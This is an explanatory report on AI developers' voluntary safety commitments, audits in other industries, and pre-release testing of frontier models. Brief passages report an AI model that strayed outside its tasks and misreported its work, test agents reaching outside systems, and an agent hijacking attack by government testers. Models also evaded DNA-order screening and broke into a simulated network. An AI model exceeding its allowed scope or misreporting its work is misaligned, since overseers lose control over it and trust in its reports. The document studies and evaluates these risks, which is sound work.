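The Future of Life Institute also graded nine developers more broadly, on 37 indicators in six areas. Its staff collected public documents and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, choosing how to weight each indicator, and the institute averaged the results. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, Anthropic scored 2.66 (a C+), OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01 (both a C in the summary table). Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got better than a D+ for its plans to control future AI that might match or exceed human abilities.

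These grades are a poor measure of whether companies keep their promises. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which no frontier developer has promised to do. Others cover test scores and lawsuits. The institute also has to trust what companies report about themselves. Anthropic and Meta, for example, say they have put most of their frameworks into practice, but outsiders cannot confirm this from the index.

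The evidence behind the grades is more useful than the grades themselves. OpenAI told the institute that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. Meta promised in its framework to publish a description of how its models should behave, but had not done so by June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, but reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and gave up a Pentagon contract over them.

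Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) said that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable alternative. That is a fair description of the pause promises and the military bans, but less fair of safety disclosure. The leading developers publish longer safety frameworks than they did in 2024, even if they commit to less in them.

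### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Some of the best evidence for self-regulation comes from Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. The company disclosed that it had at one point let AI agents with access to sensitive resources run unmonitored and unrestricted, and that it had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production training run. It also revealed a model somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5 that it planned to use only internally. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* is long and often critical, was grateful for the company's report and said he would not have expected it to admit all of this.

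Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these things, most of which outsiders would probably not have learned otherwise. But outsiders still depend on its willingness to tell them, and Mowshowitz's favourable view rests on the assumption that the company did not leave out the worst. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its board, could have asked for an outside review of the report but had not. METR, which examined the report later, said it understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had also been slow to notice some of its own problems. For example, it only found out that test agents had reached outside systems when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to check its records.

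In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it improves the filters meant to catch misuse.

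The company chose this delay unilaterally, after removing its promise of unilateral pauses. This suggests that a developer may show more restraint than its framework requires, or less than it seems to require. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, reacting to Amodei's essay, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller experiments continue in the meantime, and the company can change its mind at any time.

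The evidence from OpenAI is harder to interpret. In October the company dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they breached its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers reject this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also fear that the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

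Nobody outside the company can settle this without seeing the investigation. A company needs to protect secrets, and safety researchers can break rules like anyone else. But outside evaluators depend on employees speaking frankly to them, and an employee who watched three colleagues lose their jobs may now say less, whichever side is right. The Future of Life Institute had already found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers to publish a whistleblowing policy, but its reviewers thought OpenAI's record did not match the policy.

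Mowshowitz writes that he takes risk thresholds seriously but no longer literally. He expects a developer whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it, and a developer with an obviously dangerous model to act even if it has technically crossed no threshold. This description seems about right for Anthropic, and he thinks both Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions. But treating thresholds this way means outsiders are relying on the companies' judgment, which the thresholds were supposed to make less necessary.

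### Which promises do companies keep?

The companies' record on the 2023 commitments varies widely by promise. These are some of Wang and colleagues' results, again based only on what companies made public.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
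| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Red-team for every kind of risk listed | 2 |
| Empower their trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Commercial interest explains the top of this table well. A report on what a model can do also advertises it, and a list of forbidden uses helps a company blame the customer when something goes wrong. Commercial interest also fits some results in the transparency index. The three most open companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low rank but have little to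 gain from a high one.

Companies should want to advertise rewards for people who find flaws in their systems, since more people would then look, yet the average score on that commitment was 34% and half the companies scored zero. The low scores on model weights almost certainly reflect secrecy rather than indifference, because the weights are among the most valuable things a developer owns. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap between IBM and xAI mainly to how much each company cares about transparency, because the industry as a whole faces little pressure either way.

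The sacrifice a promise requires seems to be a better guide to whether developers keep it than the profit it brings. Joining a forum earns a company little but takes almost no effort, and everyone did it. Publishing a framework takes some work, and 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories had done it by late 2025. A company that keeps a promise to pause could lose its place at the frontier, and four leading developers have weakened theirs. These are only a few cases, and Anthropic's delay in November is evidence against the pattern. But a government that wants a developer to make a large sacrifice should probably not rely on a promise.

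### The White House accord of September 2026

Six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, were not among the signatories. The accord went in the opposite direction from the voluntary government testing that the president had ordered in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

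The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine describes in detail. The agreement's text had no deadlines until the administration's task force met the companies on December 3. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates from that meeting.

| Layer | Its purpose | First deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models during training and use for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and to keep them out of systems they should not enter | Announce a plan by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
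| An internal team | To check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form it by December 31, 2026 |
| An external auditor or evaluator | To assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board | To oversee the controls and receive the teams' and auditors' reports | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

For most of the signatories this would be a real change, at least from their written policies. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia scored zero on internal audit. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored 10% on external audit, because they mentioned outside experts without committing to an audit. Of the six companies, only OpenAI clearly described a board committee for safety. If all six carry out the accord properly, outsiders will check much more than they did in 2025.

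A company that ignores the accord faces no penalty beyond embarrassment and any informal action by the president. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but set no date. The accord does not name a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though the companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards. The minimum standards due in January are the companies' own internal ones.

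Some of the deadlines are also loosely worded. Each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by January 31, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies that make public commitments report publicly on what they did about each one, perhaps six months later. None of the dated steps requires such a report.

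Judging by the earlier record, most of the companies will probably take the December and January steps, which are easy to carry out and announce. A company could meet all of these deadlines before its auditor has examined anything. The harder step comes later, if an auditor finds that the controls on a nearly finished model do not work and the board has to decide whether to hold the model back.

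## How have self-regulation and outside audits worked elsewhere?

Under the White House accord, each AI company hires its own auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat long hired their own pollution auditors too. An experiment there is probably the best evidence on what changes when someone else chooses and pays the auditor.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, India, has required the state's more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the system worked. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent its report to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked fairly strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates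 every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its right to conduct audits.

In practice, plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees for a textile plant, the most common type in the study. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

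The researchers and the regulator put about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years, choosing them at random.

| | Usual system | Tested system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Nobody; the researchers assign auditors at random |
| Who pays | The plant, at whatever price it can get | A central pool, at an average of 45,000 rupees per audit |
| Who re-checks the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeat 20% of them without warning |
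| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half of auditors and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter |

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated measurements at some plants audited under the old rules. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% exceeded it in the re-checks. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings under the old rules falsely showed that a plant complied.

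The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors cannot explain the improvement. Some cheating continued under the new rules, with auditors placing 39% of particle readings just below the limit when re-checks found only 14% there.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. Their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower, where a standard deviation measures the typical spread of readings. J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had good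 reasons to think those readings were real.

Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator was more likely to act against the worst polluters. It usually threatened to close a plant or cut off its power when pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but seldom did so when pollution was only slightly over. Owners who expected only a warning letter had little reason to care whether their auditor told the truth.

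Because the researchers tested the four changes together, they could not measure the effect of each. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped. The other changes probably depend on one another. A randomly assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the measurements, and re-checks would be less effective if plants could still hire auditors known to be lenient. The researchers tentatively estimated that the package cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits.

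Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random across the state in 2015. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also call for random assignment, but they leave audit fees to later guidelines, and another clause refers to audits that a company itself assigns. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and authority could damage the auditors' credibility. The experiment does not show whether random assignment works without the other three changes.

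### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

American chemical companies tried to improve their behaviour without outside auditors. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt. Together they included more than 100 management practices.

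The codes specified what companies should work on but not how much they had to achieve. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of the study the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

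King and Lenox could test the programme because American factories had to report their toxic emissions to the government whether or not they were members. They used reports from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and industry.

Companies that were dirty by this measure were more likely to be members. In the main comparison, members then improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for permanent differences between companies. The results therefore don't establish that the programme made its members worse, but the researchers found no sign that members improved faster. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise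 a large improvement that had nothing to do with Responsible Care.

The researchers suspect that membership worked partly as a "smoke screen". Before the programme, outsiders could learn something from the different ways companies responded to public pressure. Afterwards, careful and careless companies could display the same commitment.

Later estimates, covering 1988 to 2001, are less one-sided. They suggest that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants, but also that membership prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents per 100 plants a year. It would make sense for companies to learn from each other how to prevent explosions, which destroy their own equipment and may kill their own staff, but to neglect routine emissions, which mostly harm the neighbours.

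The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005, but this does not seem to have worked. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared members with other chemical plants, using data up to 2010 from 821 plants, and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either. A likely reason is that outside certifiers cannot add much to weak requirements. If a code doesn't say how far to cut emissions, a company can pass an honest inspection without reducing its emissions.

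The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still runs the programme. The council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without figures for similar companies outside the programme, nobody can tell how much of that cut is due to Responsible Care.

### Credit ratings, Enron and Boeing

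Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold bundles of mortgages and other debts paid rating agencies to judge how safe the bundles were. The agencies gave their highest grades to many that later failed. The agencies were large and well known, and had more to lose from a bad reputation than a small audit firm in Gujarat.

Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that the agencies' main problem was not a lack of skill. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency and found that the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex debt products more accurately than the team closer to the business side. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap was wider where the first agency probably had more business at stake. These comparisons come close to isolating the effect of who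 pays, because the analysts were judging the same things.

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Andersen earned about as much from other work for Enron as from the audit, so a dispute over the accounts could have cost it far more than the audit fee. The scandal also destroyed Andersen, which shows that fear of ruin is not enough to prevent such failures.

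Congress responded in 2002 by restricting the other services that auditors may sell to companies they audit, and by creating the oversight board that inspects audit firms. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. American companies still hire and pay the firms that audit them. Similar rules for AI would raise the question of whether Accenture could hold both of its deals with Anthropic, one to evaluate Anthropic's models and one to promote its tools.

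Boeing's 737 MAX had a much stronger overseer, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). No airline could fly the plane until the FAA approved it, but the agency delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made this software more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not understand how much it had changed.

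The FAA had the power to stop the plane but did not know enough on its own to see that it should. Aviation regulators had long delegated checks to manufacturers while maintaining a good safety record, so the crashes do not prove that delegation always fails. But a regulator that delegates needs people who can recognise when the company has left something out. An American agency with the legal power to block AI models would have the same problem if it had to rely on the developer's own account of the model.

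### Nuclear operators and product testers

American nuclear operators are the usual example of self-regulation that works. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects each plant with teams of experts, some from other operators' plants. Joseph Rees concluded in a book that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents, and King and Lenox draw on his book to contrast the institute with Responsible Care.

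Much of the institute's strength came from the government. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut a plant down, and Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored its peers therefore risked a shutdown as well as embarrassment.

Other conditions helped too. There were few operators, and regulation limited competition between them, so they could share what they learned without losing customers to each other. An accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. There are also few frontier AI developers, and a disaster at one could lead to strict laws for the rest. But they compete fiercely, and a developer that tells its rivals how it fixed a problem may give away an advantage.

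In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King argues that effective programmes rely on pressure from government or campaign groups, and on clear and impartial evaluation. Many also use outside checkers. The nuclear institute faced such pressure but did not hand its inspections to a separate firm. Responsible Care used outside certifiers after 2005 but showed no discernible improvement. These are only two industries, but they suggest that outside pressure matters more than outside certification.

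Manufacturers of electrical goods pay laboratories such as UL to test their products against published safety standards, and shops look for the laboratory's mark. This works reasonably well, despite the conflict of interest, because a false result is easy to expose. Another laboratory can buy the same model of toaster and repeat the test, since toasters from the same factory are almost identical. Laboratories also visit factories to check whether the product has changed. Plant emissions in Gujarat could also have been measured a second time, but almost nobody did this until the experiment.

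### New York's audits of hiring software

Audits of algorithms have a shorter record. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent bias audit and publish a summary of the results. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a tool's selection rate for one group divided by its highest selection rate for any group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75.

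The law sets no minimum ratio for a tool. An employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool, although it might then face a claim under ordinary discrimination law. The city relied on publicity to change behaviour.

The city's rules specify what an audit must report but leave much to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses the law to show what remains open, including how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer may leave out some historical data, such as a particular period, as long as it discloses the choice. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) built software to help employers comply and describe further problems in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They question the reliability of the data, the demographic groups that audits cover and the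 impact ratio itself. Their company, Eticas, does this kind of work commercially, so they have an interest in more thorough audits, but they also know the practical difficulties.

All this matters only if employers commission audits, and most of the employers whose websites researchers checked in 2024 had posted none. The law applies only to tools that play a large part in a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. So an outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no posted audit uses no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law.

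The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later reviewed the city's enforcement and found it ineffective. The city had relied mainly on complaints, but rejected applicants rarely know that software scored their applications, let alone that the employer should have published an audit. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers comply.

The quality of auditors matters only for companies that are actually audited. In Gujarat, too, about 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted no audit in a given year, often because they said the rules did not apply to them. The new system did not significantly change that. A law on frontier AI could partly avoid this problem because it would cover only a handful of companies, which a regulator could list. The problem would be harder to avoid among the thousands of companies that build products on their models.

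### Audits of large platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act has a much broader audit requirement. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. They choose the auditor, but the law excludes firms that recently sold them certain other services, limits how many years a firm can audit the same company, and forbids fees that depend on the result. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. If the opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't.

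Large accounting firms have done most of these audits. In the first reports, published in late 2024, they generally concluded that platforms met many of their duties and fell short on others. This is at least better than in Gujarat, where auditors used to report only good results. The platforms also published the reports, and the European Commission can investigate and fine a platform whatever its auditor concludes.

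Researchers have been less impressed by how the auditors reached their conclusions. Some duties are easy to check, such as whether users can appeal when a platform removes a post. Others require "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against large risks, including harm to children and to elections. There is no agreed way to measure a platform's effect on an election, and no agreement on how much risk is acceptable. Auditors have to choose their own benchmarks, often starting from what the platform proposes, so the results are hard to compare across platforms or audit firms. Even a careful auditor may confirm that a platform followed a procedure without learning whether the procedure protects anyone.

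### Which lessons carry over to AI?

The lesson about incentives applies most easily to AI. Auditors in Gujarat, rating analysts and accountants at Andersen did very different work, but all were under pressure to approve because the client was paying. AI evaluators are open to the same pressure. Central payment and assignment could reduce it, although the details would have to differ. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, far more than the number of outside groups competent to examine a frontier model. Duflo and colleagues also suggest that auditors who need a long time to learn a client's business should stay for more than a year. That probably applies to evaluators of AI developers, whose systems take a while to understand.

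Re-checks should also work for AI models. A second evaluator could repeat a random sample of the first one's tests. This would be easier in one respect than re-checking a factory, because a saved copy of a model does not change between visits. The developer would have to keep that copy, along with the software and settings used in the original tests, and give the second evaluator the same access the first one had.

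AI also lacks the kind of data King and Lenox had, which companies were required to report whether or not they joined the voluntary programme. Wang and colleagues had no such data for the White House commitments, so they often could not tell whether a company had broken a promise or kept it without disclosing that it had. Compulsory incident reports, like those California's panel recommended, would help outsiders judge whether companies that make promises behave any better than those that don't.

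The parts of these schemes that depend on a stable standard are harder to copy in AI. The Gujarat regulator could pay auditors for accuracy because the limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre and a second team could measure the same chimney in the same way. No similar number exists for the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon. If two evaluators disagree about that chance, the regulator may never find out which one was wrong, so it can't base their pay on accuracy. Product testing in AI also lacks a stable standard, because developers replace models every few months and new abilities make old tests too easy.

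Auditors of AI developers can still check many plain facts, such as whether monitoring was switched on. Such facts are more like pollution readings than forecasts are, and re-checks could catch an auditor who got them wrong. For larger judgments, Responsible Care is a warning. A developer whose safety framework promises only "appropriate" measures could pass an honest audit every year without becoming any safer.

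## How does outside testing before release work, and what can it show?

Outside testers of an AI model have no fixed limit like Gujarat's to test against, so they have to choose what to measure. SecureBio, the nonprofit that specialises in biology, has published enough about its work on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to show how such a test works.

### One test from contract to release

SecureBio and the developer first agree on terms, and SecureBio publishes the ones it insists on. It asks for money to cover its costs in some engagements and accepts none in others, but never takes payment that depends on the results. It chooses its own methods. Developers may not train models on its questions, and they see only summary scores, which makes it harder to prepare a model for particular questions. SecureBio also keeps one set of questions entirely to itself. If a model does much worse on this private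 set than on the other questions, it may have seen the other questions before.

OpenAI gave the testers access on October 26, 2026, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). They received several versions of the model. Some had the full safeguards that customers would get. One lacked the classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous biology requests. Another, called "railfree", lacked both the classifiers and the model's trained refusals. By comparing versions, testers can learn which safeguard stops a request.

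SecureBio gave the models difficult written questions, long computer tasks, and a mix of dangerous and harmless requests. Its virologists also questioned the models by hand. On one virology exam, the version without classifiers scored about 61%, compared with 21.6% for human experts.

Testers try to draw out a model's full ability, a step called elicitation, because a badly worded task or too little time can make a model do worse than it could. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance, while SecureBio kept control of the methods. The exam scores leave out questions that the model refused, so they measure how well it did on the questions it answered, not how much help a customer would get.

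The most important finding came from a task in which a model tries to get past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Earlier test versions of OpenAI's models had refused every such request, even without classifiers, but this one refused only 2.1%. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on October 30, and OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused all along, so ordinary customers would probably not have noticed the fault. But people sometimes trick their way past classifiers, and developers may switch them off for trusted users, so the model's own refusals still matter.

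SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17, and SecureBio published its findings on December 2. Under SecureBio's terms, a developer sees the public report before publication and can point out confidential business information for removal, but cannot remove unfavourable results.

These terms don't let SecureBio stop a release, so the decision stays with OpenAI. The company's own tests, not outside ones, led it to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model strayed outside its tasks and sometimes misreported its work. In August, OpenAI had said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the first Astra model's hacking abilities before deployment (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over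 potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

### From ordinary questions to the model's weights

People who test only the public product can study the model only with its safeguards on, and usage limits may stop them from asking enough questions to get reliable results. A developer can give testers much more access before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides possible access into three levels.

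| Level | What testers can do with the model | Information about the model | When this level might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black box" | Ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2, "grey box" | Also see some of the internal workings, such as how probable each next word was | Substantial | A model with much greater abilities than the last |
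| AL3, "white box" | Also see all of the internal workings and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in abilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Testers who question a version of a model without safeguards learn more about its abilities than a customer could, but they may still be unable to inspect its internal workings and see only what it writes. Its written reasoning, or chain of thought, helps them tell whether it failed a task because it refused, made a poor attempt or lacked the ability.

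Word probabilities make the measurements more precise and can reduce the number of times testers must repeat a question. A tester who sees only answers may have to ask the same question hundreds of times to learn how often the model would give a dangerous answer. With white-box access, testers can also look inside the model for abilities that its answers don't reveal, or retrain a copy to see what it can then do. They may not need their own copy of the weights, because the developer can run some of these experiments for them through a controlled interface.

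If outsiders can read the developer's internal documents about its tests, training data and safeguards, they can look for things its staff missed and check whether the company published only its best results.

Deeper access creates risks for the developer. Testers could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, and someone could work out a model's size from its word probabilities. Staff must also spend time supervising the testers. Charnock and colleagues think that precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised document rooms, would probably deal with most of these problems. They add that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often volunteer for outside tests. That is a weak argument for deeper access, because companies that volunteer also decide how much the testers see.

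The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not say what that means in practice. It may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose matching their three levels of access to these three phrases, but the code does not include this matching.

### Four days instead of twenty

Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a standard from their industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum. It sets minimum conditions for access, conflicts of interest, control over methods and openness about results. Evaluators answer a list of questions about how fully each test met these conditions, so readers can see where it fell short. The standard is voluntary, so it cannot make a developer offer good conditions.

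Under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. According to SecureBio's disclosure about the first Astra model, which NPR described, OpenAI agreed to five days. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ultimately received four.

That was an unusually short test, but others have also been rushed. SecureBio had a week with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra on the 15th weekday after access began, but it received the updated launch candidates only on the tenth. With more time, testers can design tests for the particular model, fix faulty tests and rerun those that gave surprising results.

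Testers also rely on the developer to tell them which version of a model reflects what will be released. SecureBio had access to several checkpoints (saved versions) of GPT-5.6 Sol. The results in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* come from the one that testers were told was representative of the launch version.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside tests and specify how extensive they should be. Without such a law, an evaluator that turns down a four-day test may not get to test the model at all.

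### Who does the testing

The main outside testers differ in what they are for and who pays them. They all depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

| Tester | Mandate | Access | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests leading models before and after release, as part of a government department | Unreleased models, often with safeguards removed | The British government |
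| CAISI | Tests models for the US government, mainly for national-security risks | Unreleased models, under voluntary agreements | The US government; $10 million a year, according to AP |
| METR | Evaluates frontier models as an independent nonprofit | Some unreleased models | No payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products |
| SecureBio | Evaluates biological abilities and safeguards as a nonprofit | Unreleased models, some without safeguards | Some companies cover the cost of a test |

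The British institute cannot approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains. As of August 2026, the US administration still had not settled how long its reviews would last or what access reviewers would have, according to Mint's *Why is OpenAI slowing down the release of its new Astra*.

State testers have expertise that private testers would struggle to match. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the institute works with the country's cyber security centre and defence scientists. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that outside testers can be particularly helpful in classified areas, where developers may lack the necessary data.

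The British and American bodies also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The network completed its first shared guidance in 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* covers tests that software can mark. It does not yet cover three harder kinds of testing, which are some of the most useful for frontier models: attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something.

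### Have outside tests led to fixes?

In the case of the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra, an outside test clearly led to a fix before release. In another well-documented case, from 2025, CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf, and learned how the system was built. But it found two security flaws only when it attacked the released product, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

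At first the flaws looked useless to an attacker. The team then combined them with a method for hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the customer on websites the customer had logged into. Early access helped the testers understand the product, but they found the flaws after customers had already started using it.

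OpenAI also says that its work with the two government bodies strengthened its safeguards against biological misuse. The British government makes a similar claim about the institute's findings more generally. Both have reasons to publicise their successes, and neither account shows how often developers leave a reported fault unfixed. Still, these cases show that outsiders catch real problems that developers missed.

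### The British hacking test of December 2026

On December 1, 2026, the UK institute published the results of its hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, which simulates a company network that holds sensitive research. The institute spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike in the institute's earlier tests, nobody had deliberately planted a way in.

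The models' only instruction was to take control of the research part of the network by obtaining an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. The results below come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
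|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations.

Several conditions made the attack easier. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. One set of Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the setup also let the models reach internal systems without breaking in from outside, although they had no login details. The results are therefore best read as showing what the models can do after an attacker has gained a foothold. In the next version, the institute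 plans to test attacks that start from outside the network and from inside it.

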